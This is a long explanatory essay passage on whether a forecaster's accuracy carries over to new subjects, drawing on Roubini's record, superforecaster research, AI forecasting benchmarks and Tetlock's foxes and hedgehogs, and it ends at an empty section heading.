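A bold forecast can also be worth hearing for its reasoning. In a 2006 speech at the International Monetary Fund, the economist Nouriel Roubini argued that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. FT Alphaville defends the speech, saying it would have been useful even if the recession had been milder, because it explained how the parts of the system depended on each other. That is a good reason to read the speech but a weaker reason to believe Roubini's next forecast, particularly on another subject.

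### Customers who keep buying flops

Repeated failure may be stronger evidence of poor judgment than one famous success is of good judgment. The best-known data come from shopping. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) followed 127,925 customers of a US convenience store chain for two years. Of the 8,809 new products they bought, only 40% were still on sale three years after their introduction.

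The researchers used one set of new products to group customers by how many failed products they had bought. They then tested whether each group's purchases in the first 15 weeks after a product's launch predicted which products in a second set would survive. Some customers were "harbingers" of failure: the more of a new product they bought, the less likely it was to survive. For example, people who had bought Diet Crystal Pepsi were more likely to have bought Frito Lay Lemonade, and both drinks failed. Customers who bought a failing product repeatedly were an even stronger sign of failure than those who bought it once.

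Simester, Tucker and Yang (2019), in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, tested whether the pattern extends to other choices. They identified "harbinger zip codes" from purchases at one retailer. Households there also bought unusual products at a second retailer and gave money to congressional candidates who were less likely to win than those favored in neighboring zip codes. House prices in these zip codes also rose more slowly. The researchers followed households that moved and concluded that the effect has more to do with where people choose to live than with neighbors influencing each other.

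This is a kind of transfer between surprisingly distant subjects, but the customers were not forecasting anything. Anderson and colleagues attribute the result to unusual tastes, since harbingers also tend to buy established products that few other people want. People buy an odd lemonade because they like it, and a donor may support a candidate without expecting a victory. The later results also describe neighborhoods, whose averages can be predictable even when the individuals in them are not.

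In the first study, both good and bad picks carried over to other products. Customers who bought a success such as the Swiffer mop were more likely to buy other successes, such as Arizona Iced Tea. The second study focuses on harbingers of failure, so it does not show that failure carries over further than success. For technology, the closest parallel is probably an enthusiast whose tastes differ from most people's, and who loved virtual worlds and digital collectibles before they flopped. Such a person's excitement about a new AI gadget might be a mild sign that it will sell poorly. It would be weak evidence about whether AI systems will become more capable, because that does not depend on whether buyers share the enthusiast's tastes.

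### Investors who succeed again

Investors make forecasts and lose money when they are wrong. Stock fund managers rarely repeat their success. A column in Scientific American cites a study of 452 managed funds from 1990 to 2009, of which only 13 beat the market average. The column also reports that the winners in one period are not the winners in the next.

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, are the usual counterexample. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson, 2020) found that each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments predicted an up to 8% higher rate of companies going public among its later ones. This advantage faded with time. Early success came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which firms did not remain able to do. But success let them join larger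 groups of investors and buy into companies at later, safer stages. A venture investor's second success may therefore owe a lot to the reputation created by the first, even if the first was lucky.

In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) describe a similar problem in pop music, based on an analysis of 8,297 acts on the US Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40th and 45th place on average. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single. Liu and Tsay suggest that word of mouth amplifies early luck, so the biggest hits are weaker evidence of talent than moderately big ones.

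A commentator who becomes famous for predicting one crash may get better contacts, more invitations and a larger audience for the next prediction. Better contacts could improve their forecasts somewhat, much as better deals improve a venture firm's returns, but a larger audience only makes them look more authoritative.

### What people who called the crash predicted next

Roubini is the best-documented example. Joe Keohane collected Roubini's failed predictions in a 2011 article quoted in Institutional Economics' *Roubini*. In October 2008, Roubini predicted that hundreds of hedge funds would fail and that governments would have to close the markets for a week or two. In January 2009, he said that oil would stay below $40 all year, but it finished near $80. That March, he predicted that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would fall below 600. It ended the year above 1,115, according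 to Econlib, which adds that a strategy of differing from the consensus can produce both spectacular successes and spectacular failures.

These misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because Keohane selected them just as Roubini's admirers selected the hit. The three calls also count as little more than one, since they all assumed that the crisis would keep getting worse. And Roubini did not stay gloomy. In May 2014 he told a hedge fund conference that, next to a fellow panelist, "you should call me Dr. Boom", according to Fortune (2014). In August 2024, when investors feared a recession, he said that the data did not suggest a hard landing anytime soon, as Fortune (2024) reported. The US economy kept growing for the rest of the year, so he got a call right that a constant pessimist would have missed.

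Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst whom a 2011 New York Times headline called "a seer on banks", warned about banks before the crisis. She then predicted widespread defaults by US towns, cities and states, which did not happen. This was a fairly small change of subject compared with moving from banks to AI.

These cases are too few to show how forecasters who called a crash do in general, and journalists wrote about them because they were dramatic. A fairer test would score many forecasters on all their predictions. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues describe one attempt, by the research firm CXO Advisory Group, which ranked 68 market forecasters on 6,582 forecasts. That averages nearly 100 each, about the number usually needed to tell skill from luck. But CXO weighted every forecast equally, so a correct crash warning counted no more than a routine call, and it did not adjust for how many forecasts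 each person had made.

People often trust a forecaster on new subjects because of one famous correct prediction. CFA Institute's *Nouriel Roubini* (2019) introduces an interview about crypto and other subjects by citing his correct call on housing and concluding that he was "well worth a listen". The same reasoning now supports two different forecasts about AI. Dean Baker, who warned of both the dot-com and housing bubbles, expects an AI-driven crash. Roubini foresees a long boom driven by technology, according to his website, which mentions the forecast under the heading "What Nouriel got right". They could both turn out to be right, since the dot-com crash did not stop the internet from spreading. But an investor can't decide whether to sell AI stocks by asking who predicted the last crash.

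## Do accurate forecasters stay accurate when the subject changes?

The largest attempt to score many people on all their forecasts was the US intelligence tournament mentioned earlier, which the research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. It drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016). The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, found that people who forecast some political and economic events well usually forecast others well too. Almost nobody has measured whether the same people also forecast technology well.

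### How the project found its best forecasters

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, one of five university-based teams that answered the same questions. IARPA chose the questions, so no team could pick ones that suited its members. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required them to have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of tests. On a three-item test of careful reasoning, the participants Mellers and colleagues studied scored 2.10 on average, close to the 2.18 average for MIT students. The project therefore measured differences in skill within an unusually able group.

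In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and to work alone, alone but with access to other people's forecasts, or in teams of about 15. Probability training and teamwork each improved accuracy, so the researchers kept both for the second year. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end of each season, the researchers ranked everyone, called the top 2% superforecasters, and put them in elite teams for the next season.

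The questions covered politics, economics and conflict around the world. They included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012, and whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 days at most. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%.

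Superforecasters earned that title by predicting political and economic events, mostly less than a year ahead, and few of those events were improbable. Public arguments about new technology are often about improbable events a decade away. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five, ten or twenty.

### How much of the accuracy lasted?

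People who write about superforecasters often quote a correlation of 0.65 between a person's accuracy in one year and the next, and the finding that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year. Kokotajlo gives both figures, which became widely known through Tetlock's 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner.

The project's main research papers support the general claim but measure it in other ways. Mellers and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.88 across all the questions from the two years. Their participants attempted 121 questions on average, so by the Spearman-Brown formula a single question has a reliability of about 0.06, close to the 0.05 in the earlier illustration. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters did not fall back toward the average in either of two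 consecutive years. The correlations between season rankings mentioned earlier, 0.37 and 0.44, are well below 0.65. Kokotajlo suspects that even 0.65 understates lasting skill, because unpaid volunteers have children or change jobs and stop following the news.

The two popular figures, a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and 70% of superforecasters staying in the top 2%, are also hard to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 means that only about 27% of the people in the top 2% should be there again a year later. For 70% to stay, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. The most likely explanation is that superforecasters worked in elite teams, where they shared information and checked each other's reasoning. Working in a team had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy, compared with 0.22 for intelligence. The 70% probably reflects this help as well as the superforecasters'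 own skill, and most commentators forecast without such help.

Luck and elite teams can't explain all of the consistency, though. Mellers and colleagues left the elite teams out of their main analysis. After the first 25 questions closed, when people had attempted about 15 each, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst of the remaining forecasters. Over the other 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. This is compatible with the estimate that it takes about 100 questions to identify a skilled person, because 15 questions reveal little about one forecaster, but luck largely averages out over a group of 100.

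### Past scores against intelligence tests

A listener who has no scored record for someone might look at general ability instead. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared both kinds of evidence in a later IARPA tournament. In 2018, 326 volunteers answered geopolitical questions after taking tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The test results, together with age, gender and education, explained about 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between people. They explained 11% among paid online workers in 2019.

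Past performance predicted accuracy better than the tests did once 20 questions had resolved. After 80 questions in 2018, a model that combined past performance with the tests explained 57% of the differences in accuracy on the remaining questions. In 2019 the researchers needed 200 questions to reach 53%. The 2018 figure dropped to 34% when they used a simpler score that ignored how far ahead people had forecast.

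In the 2018 study, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did, until about 40 questions had resolved. The model also included the number of questions each person had answered, so the forecast count partly reflects how often people revised their forecasts. A public commentator who made one prediction about crypto in 2021 and never revisited it has given no evidence of that habit.

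Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question how well their results would generalize to other domains. They expect past performance to be even more informative where forecasters know the subject well, but they did not test this.

The strongest evidence so far that forecasting skill is general comes from the one-hour test mentioned earlier, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, whose latest version explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters, and two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile. An earlier version, described in an article also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* in the newsletter Telling the Future, explained a little over 60% of the variation. Its reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%, and answers to real forecasting questions added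 the rest. That version was better at identifying poor forecasters than elite ones.

It is easy to read too much into the 75%. It implies that test scores have a correlation of about 0.87 with people's average accuracy over a mix of events. In such an average, strengths and weaknesses on particular subjects mostly cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the lasting variation in accuracy on any subject is general and half is specific to that subject, and that the mix covers ten subjects. Then

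general share of the average = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 91%

but general skill still makes up only 50% of the variation on any one subject. Under these assumptions, a test of general skill that explains 75% of the variation in the average would explain about 41% on a single subject, such as technology. That would still be useful.

The type of question also matters. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot study for the project that produced the test. Each of the 170 participants answered 15 forecasting questions on subjects such as economics, politics and popular entertainment. Every question was about the future value of something with a published history, and a layperson could understand it. A question about how many rides a robotaxi company will report next quarter is quite similar. A question about whether AI will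 do most office work by 2035 has no such history, and people may disagree about what would count as a yes.

Merkle and colleagues' model assumes that one number can fully describe a person's ability on the reasoning tests. They call this assumption "surely incorrect", though convenient for prediction.

### Better reasoning, but about what?

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, are sometimes cited as having shown that superforecasters' skill extends to new fields. They tested something narrower. In two online surveys, they gave reasoning tasks to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates, with 173 superforecasters in the first survey and 67 in the second. One task asked which pieces of evidence would best show who had sent a coded message. Another gave the rate of breast cancer among women of 40 and the accuracy of mammograms, and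 asked how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. (The answer is just under 8%, far lower than most people guess.)

Superforecasters matched or beat the other groups. They were also at least as consistent in the numbers they attached to words such as "likely". Some of the statements containing these words were about technologies, including an HIV vaccine on sale by 2030 and private trips to the moon by 2040. But the researchers asked what number each word conveyed, not whether the event would happen, so the answers don't measure accuracy on technology.

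The comparison is also flawed because the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, while the superforecasters had worked in teams. Some of the gap may come from practice and teamwork. Still, the results make it more plausible that forecasting skill is general. Someone who handles base rates correctly in a medical puzzle can apply the same skill to crypto and AI if they can find a sensible base rate.

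### Generalists against experts

If forecasting skill were entirely general, superforecasters should beat domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the subject, in the experts' own fields. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed every study they could find and found surprisingly thin evidence for the common belief that they do. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it found a forecaster advantage of about 3%.

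Much of the belief that accurate forecasters stay accurate when the subject changes rests on a claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by about 30%. Mellers and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2017 paper, citing a study by Goldstein and others. But that study compared a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events, with the most accurate of about twenty methods for combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. The researchers picked that method after seeing the results. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

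Leech and Yagudin's first version also credited superforecasters with the win. A reader, Tim Oliver, commented that the winning method had used thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group. Leech and Yagudin corrected their text. They also report that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a simple average of its forecasters did notably worse. So a large part of the 30% probably came from how the project combined forecasts, a method that an individual commentator cannot use.

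The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. Another commenter, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for intelligence agencies, noted that analysts tend to be specialists, while the tournament's questions covered a wide range of subjects. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often this happened. The study is therefore weak evidence for either side in the argument about generalists and experts, and Leech accepted this in reply.

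There are few newer comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, has scored 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament on existential risk for superforecasters and domain experts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

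Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein sorted the known predictors of forecasting skill into five groups, roughly in order of strength. Past accuracy came first and expertise came last. The expertise group includes education, publications and media appearances, which are often why journalists call someone for a quote. But the ranking comes from participants in forecasting studies, where few questions fall within any one person's specialty, so it doesn't rule out that a chip engineer knows more about chips than a superforecaster does.

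Together, these studies suggest that a good generalist can roughly match a specialist on questions that resolve within about a year. But the generalists in these studies each had a hundred or more scored forecasts. A commentator with one famous prediction about crypto has neither that record nor an expert's knowledge of AI.

### When does experience produce skill?

Some experts forecast very well in their own fields. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for this. The environment has to be regular, so that similar signs are usually followed by similar outcomes, and people need many chances to practice with prompt, clear feedback. Citing their paper, Mellers and colleagues give as examples meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, whose probabilities match how often events happen, at least in their own domains.

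Technology forecasters get little feedback, and what they learn from one technology may not apply to the next. A meteorologist who forecasts rain finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, and does so hundreds of times a year. Someone who predicts what a technology will do in five years has to wait five years for one answer, and people may still disagree about it. A person could write about technology for thirty years and see only a handful of clear outcomes. By the time an outcome is known, the next technology may differ in what it costs, who regulates it and how it fails.

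The same person can get good feedback on one question and almost none on another. An engineer who works on self-driving cars learns within days whether a software change reduced errors in a simulator, so the engineer's judgment about such changes should improve with experience. But the engineer gets little practice at predicting when regulators will allow the cars or whether passengers will pay for them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore apply to each type of prediction an expert makes, rather than to the expert's job as a whole.

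Political forecasting also looks unpromising by these standards, as Mellers and colleagues acknowledged in their earlier paper. Feedback is usually slow, and the situation keeps changing. They cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more easily swayed by the wording of a choice than college students, perhaps because the analysts had learned bad habits in such an environment. The tournament supplied some of the missing feedback by recalculating people's Brier scores every time a question closed.

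That feedback may also explain why they found that scores on a test of visual puzzles, a common measure of intelligence, had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy over the first 50 questions but only 0.10 over the last 50. Practice may have partly made up for differences in ability. If so, some of the best forecasters' skill by the end was specific to this kind of question, and they might have to rebuild that part in a new field. The pattern could have other causes, such as differences between the early and late questions.

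### The same people on different subjects

To measure transfer directly, researchers could score the same people on, say, 100 political questions and 100 technology questions, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Very few studies have done anything like this, and none of those discussed here reports that correlation.

Among the forecasting tournaments, the Good Judgment Project comes closest to testing this. Its forecasters' accuracy carried over between short and long questions and between regions, but all the questions were about politics and economics. Tetlock's earlier study compared experts inside and outside their specialties, again mainly in politics.

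Forecasting sites have data that researchers could use. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) sorts questions from the site Metaculus by category, including 65 on politics, 32 on economics and 17 on sports that the site's top forecasters answered. Such numbers are small for this purpose. With a reliability of 0.05 per question, a person's score would have a reliability of about 0.77 on the political questions and 0.47 on the sports questions, even if they answered every one. If true skill on the two subjects had a correlation of 0.6, the scores would show one of only

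0.6 × √(0.77 × 0.47) ≈ 0.36

Forecasters' accuracy scores in two subjects can therefore be weakly correlated even when their underlying skills are fairly strongly correlated. Researchers would need many questions on each subject to distinguish this from a real failure of skill to transfer.

Another approach is to look for habits that accompany accuracy in more than one field. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied the reasons people gave for their forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public site. The 500 most accurate forecasters expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language and wrote more about the past than the 500 least accurate. Some of these habits also accompanied accuracy in stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings.

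This suggests that good forecasters in different fields share some habits. But the stock analysts were different people from the forecasters on the site, so the study can't show that anyone's skill carried over. Excluding the most active, the site's forecasters also averaged only about nine explained forecasts each, so many in the top group were probably there by luck.

### What AI forecasting systems add

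AI forecasting systems routinely answer questions on many subjects, so they can show whether accuracy on one subject is a safe guide to accuracy on another. Such comparisons are mostly missing for people. The results for AI systems may not apply to people, however, because a model that has learned from a large part of the internet may not have the same gaps as a person who knows politics but not biology.

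Early results suggested that knowing a subject helps in forecasting it. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues tested how much various models already knew about events in each category, then scored the models' forecasts of other events. In politics, the arts and education, the models that knew more also forecast considerably better. But models that know more may also reason better, which could explain some of the difference.

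More recent models vary widely by subject too. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models 287 questions in nine domains. The models could search for information published before July 1, 2026, and the questions resolved after that date. The researchers convert Brier scores to an index on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

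Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. The table gives the models' average score in their strongest domain and their two weakest. The last column shows the score for always forecasting the share of questions that resolved "yes", a share nobody could have known in advance.

| Domain | Questions | Resolved "yes" | Average of eight models | Constant forecast at the "yes" rate |
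|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 24 | 62% | 63.2 | 51.5 |
| Weather | 13 | 69% | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Culture | 16 | 69% | 49.1 | 53.8 |

The models could distinguish health outcomes that would happen from those that would not, but on weather and culture they did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. A person who saw only the health results would have badly overestimated the same models' accuracy on culture. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting forecasting performance with the domains tested.

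Skill doesn't explain all of the gaps, because some subjects are harder for everyone and luck matters a great deal with only 13 to 24 questions per domain. Averaging eight models doesn't remove that luck, because they all answered the same questions. The averages also don't show whether the best model on health was the best on culture, which would be closer to testing whether the people who forecast best on one subject also forecast best on another. They do show that a forecaster's high score on one subject can't be assumed to carry over to another.

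The models that read the most pages per question gained the most from search (a rank correlation of 0.83). A model's accuracy without search was a poor predictor of how much it would gain. People who update their forecasts often and spend more time on a question also tend to be more accurate, so effort may be one of the habits that carry over most easily from one subject to another. But every model became less accurate in at least one domain when it could search. On geopolitics, searching helped little or did harm on average, perhaps because much of the news consisted of competing predictions.

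A forecaster's accuracy in a category depends heavily on which questions the category includes. Of the 27 technology questions, 78% resolved "yes", and many were about whether an announced event, such as the release of a new AI model, would happen on schedule. A technology booster who answered "yes" to every question would have been correct on about 21. That record would be weak evidence of the booster's judgment on whether a technology will change the economy, even though both kinds of prediction count as "technology".

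An overall score can also hide where a forecaster's accuracy comes from. ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with superforecasters and other people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on it (Dominus 2026, *the copier line*). Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price. By August 11, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus calculated that 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest to beating it.

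On questions like these, a forecaster who knows little about any of the subjects can do well on all of them by staying close to the market price. Knowing when to trust other people's estimates is a useful skill, and it should work for technology wherever a good market exists. It is much less help in judging the commentators people cite about AI, because they usually became known by disagreeing with the market, as critics of crypto did in 2021, rather than by following it.

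## Do foxes carry their accuracy to new subjects better than hedgehogs?

Philip Tetlock tested experts' political forecasts for about twenty years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He called experts who reason from one big idea hedgehogs and experts who draw on many ideas foxes. Foxes forecast better both inside and outside their specialties, but the gap was wider inside them, so the distinction may be less useful for judging someone who has just changed subjects.

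The labels come from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's essay on Leo Tolstoy's theory of history. Berlin took them from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus, which LessWrong Wiki's *Cognitive style* translates as "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing."

### How Tetlock tested the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties, as David Epstein notes in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Some accounts mention about 28,000 forecasts, while Epstein mentions 82,361 probability estimates.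 These are probably the same data, since at three estimates per forecast, 82,361 estimates would make about 27,500 forecasts.

Tetlock scored the answers with measures related to the Brier score. He compared the experts with random guessing, which he nicknamed the chimp, and with several statistical rules. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the results on a combined measure on which higher is better:

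| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious projection of each case's past | 0.035 |
| Best statistical models | 0.070 |

Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, and foxes did worse than a rule that projected the past forward. The best statistical models beat foxes by more than foxes beat hedgehogs, explaining 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, compared with 20% for the best foxes and less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. So anyone forecasting a quantity with a long published history should probably start with a formula, whichever kind of expert is available. New technologies often have no such history, which may be one reason people turn to commentators.

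### How the scale works

Tetlock compared the experts' accuracy with their backgrounds, beliefs and styles of reasoning, and found that style of reasoning had the strongest link. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and left-wing or right-wing views made no significant difference.

Tetlock measured thinking style with a questionnaire. One item described Berlin's hedgehog and fox and asked people to place themselves between the two. People scored closer to the hedgehog end if they agreed that we are closer than many think to simple explanations of politics, or that they dislike questions with many possible answers. They scored closer to the fox end if they agreed that they are eager to consider other opinions even after making up their minds. Tetlock weighted the items using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together.

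*Quiz*, another Overcoming Bias post, lists 13 items and converts the weights into points, for scores from −54 (hedgehog) to 54 (fox). Only two items, worth 9 of the 54 points, mention politics. The others ask mostly about general habits, such as making important decisions quickly, so researchers could use the scale on technology commentators with few changes. The post's author, who knew that foxes had done better and tried to correct for it, scored −7. The labels describe the two ends of a scale, and many people are near the middle.

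### Inside and outside their specialties

Tetlock also asked experts about subjects outside their fields. On average, specialists forecast about as well as these outsiders. According to the economist John Kay, both did much better than undergraduates, who had only a one-page summary of each issue. Menand's New Yorker review, *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that journalists and attentive newspaper readers are probably as good at reading a new situation as distinguished political scientists.

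These averages combine foxes, who forecast better in their own fields than outside them, with hedgehogs, who forecast worse in their own fields. Hedgehogs' long-range forecasts about their own fields were especially weak. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, suggests this is because hedgehogs become less accurate the further ahead they project a rigid view, and less flexible the more they know. An expert with thirty years of reading can find support for a favorite theory in almost any situation.

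If the same pattern holds for technology, hedgehogs who move from crypto to AI should do no worse on AI than they did on crypto, and perhaps slightly better. They may get worse as they spend years on AI and collect more arguments for their theory. Foxes should lose some accuracy at first, because what they knew about crypto no longer helps them, but they should regain it as they learn about AI.

The correlations of 0.39 and 0.31 mentioned earlier show that some of the experts' accuracy carried over. Foxlike habits may explain part of this, since foxes were more accurate in both settings, but the correlations don't show how much.

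### One theory for every technology

In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs tended to use one analytical tool in many different domains. They were more likely than foxes to call an outcome certain or impossible, and more likely to say "moreover" than "however". A technology skeptic of this kind might believe that hype always collapses, and a booster that exponential trends always continue. Each will predict correctly for several technologies that fit the theory before getting one wrong that doesn't.

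Suppose a hedgehog is right about every technology that fits their theory and wrong about all others, while a fox is right 70% of the time about both kinds. If the last three technologies all fit the theory, the hedgehog got all three right, but a fox had a 34% chance of doing so. Someone who initially thought an expert was equally likely to be a hedgehog or a fox should be 74% sure the expert is a hedgehog after learning that they got all three right.

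That person's chance of being right about a fourth technology depends on how likely it is to fit the theory too. If that likelihood is 50%, three correct calls should lower the listener's confidence in the next one from 60% to 55%. If it is 90%, they should raise that confidence from 80% to 85%. At 70%, the fox's success rate, they should leave it unchanged. The listener therefore needs to judge whether AI resembles the earlier technologies in the way that matters to the theory, which can't be learned from the forecaster's record.

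This problem is harder to detect than general optimism or skepticism. Someone who believes that exponential trends always win may endorse technologies whose costs fall steadily and dismiss the others. That person could correctly predict some successes and some failures, which would rule out a blanket booster or skeptic, and still be applying one rule to everything. The best way to find out is to read the reasons behind the predictions and see whether those reasons ever change.

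Hedgehogs also learn less from their mistakes. Tetlock asked experts in advance how much a given outcome should change their minds, then checked how much it did. According to LeCompte, after a failed forecast, hedgehogs changed their views by 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required and foxes by 59%. After a successful forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

Suppose a hedgehog and a fox each give their own theory a 60% chance of being right. One forecast fails, which should lower that chance by 20 percentage points, and the next succeeds, which should raise it by 20. The fox lowers its estimate to 48%, then returns to 60%. The hedgehog lowers its estimate only to 56%, then raises it to 72%, ending up more confident even though the two results should have canceled out.

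Experts whose forecasts failed often said they had almost been right, or had been wrong only about the timing. Hedgehogs used these defenses more than foxes did. The timing defense is especially convenient in technology, where a skeptic can say the crash is still coming and a booster can say the breakthrough is just late.

Tetlock's findings may apply to some technology hedgehogs more than others. His hedgehogs did badly partly because they predicted too much change, when political conditions usually stayed the same. A booster who expects every technology to transform the economy and a skeptic who keeps predicting a market crash would both make the same kind of error. A skeptic who thinks new technologies seldom change much would avoid it. However, extreme views made both optimistic and pessimistic hedgehogs less accurate, because the optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better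 and the pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse.

Detailed scenarios can mislead foxes more than hedgehogs. When experts in some of Tetlock's experiments imagined in detail several ways events might unfold, foxes gave the alternatives probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The limited evidence on accuracy suggests that their forecasts also got worse. Hedgehogs were less affected because they mostly dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories. A fox who reads many vivid stories about AI, whether utopian or disastrous, may therefore give all of them too much credence.

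### Do famous experts forecast worse?

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes the correlation between fame and accuracy as mildly negative, and reports that none of the links between accuracy and experts' backgrounds and accomplishments was statistically significant. Kay's summary of Tetlock's findings, that the more famous an expert was, the worse their forecasts were, is therefore too strong.

There is better evidence that fame goes with overconfidence. Tetlock found that experts who argued in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28), though both correlations are modest. If both traits follow a bell curve, 0.28 means that an expert whose arguments are less balanced than average has about a 59% chance of being more prominent than average. Tetlock thinks the causation runs both ways, since overconfident experts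 are more quotable and may also seek more attention. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs provide better sound bites.

Listeners should therefore trust a commentator only slightly less for being famous. Fame probably matters more because it affects which commentators people hear at all. If journalists prefer unqualified predictions, hedgehogs will be more common among both famous AI skeptics and famous AI boosters than among experts whom nobody interviews. A debate between two famous people can then make it seem that only two theories are available.

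### Did the questions favor foxes?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought it underestimated experts. In a post on Econlib (2005), he objected that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would consider dumb. Caplan argued that these are the questions on which a field has reached a solid consensus, so leaving them out hides much of what experts know. On Econlib (2007), he added that the questions Tetlock did ask were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, meaning random guessers. Tetlock had already divided the possible answers into reasonable categories, so a random guess could not be absurd.

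Caplan is probably right about the comparison with random guessing, since experts would have looked much better if Tetlock had asked easy questions, such as whether Canada would invade the United States. But foxes and hedgehogs answered the same questions, so his objection matters less for the gap between them. Easier questions would probably have narrowed that gap, because both groups would have answered them correctly. People who cite a commentator's record on AI are also usually arguing about something experts dispute, which is the kind of question Tetlock asked. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Caplan's first post, called the objection a fine hypothesis and hoped somebody would test it.

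In 2023, Tetlock and his colleagues wrote that reviewers of the book had often exaggerated how poorly the experts performed, and that the book did not show that a dart-throwing chimp could match their forecasts.

Another objection, from a reader of Caplan's second post, is that foxes qualify their statements so heavily that they seem right only if we ignore the qualifications. That may be a fair complaint about newspaper columns, but Tetlock's experts had to give probabilities. A fox who hedged every question by giving each of the three outcomes the same probability would have scored no better than a guesser, and foxes did better than that on average.

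Tetlock tested many possible predictors of accuracy, and with enough tries one of them may look important by luck. The link with thinking style was significant at the 1% level, meaning that luck alone would produce one so strong less than 1% of the time. But if Tetlock had tested a dozen independent measures that had nothing to do with accuracy, at least one would still have had an 11% chance of reaching that level. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that actively open-minded thinking, a similar trait, also predicted accuracy in the intelligence agency's tournament, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

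### What about hedgehogs' bold successes?

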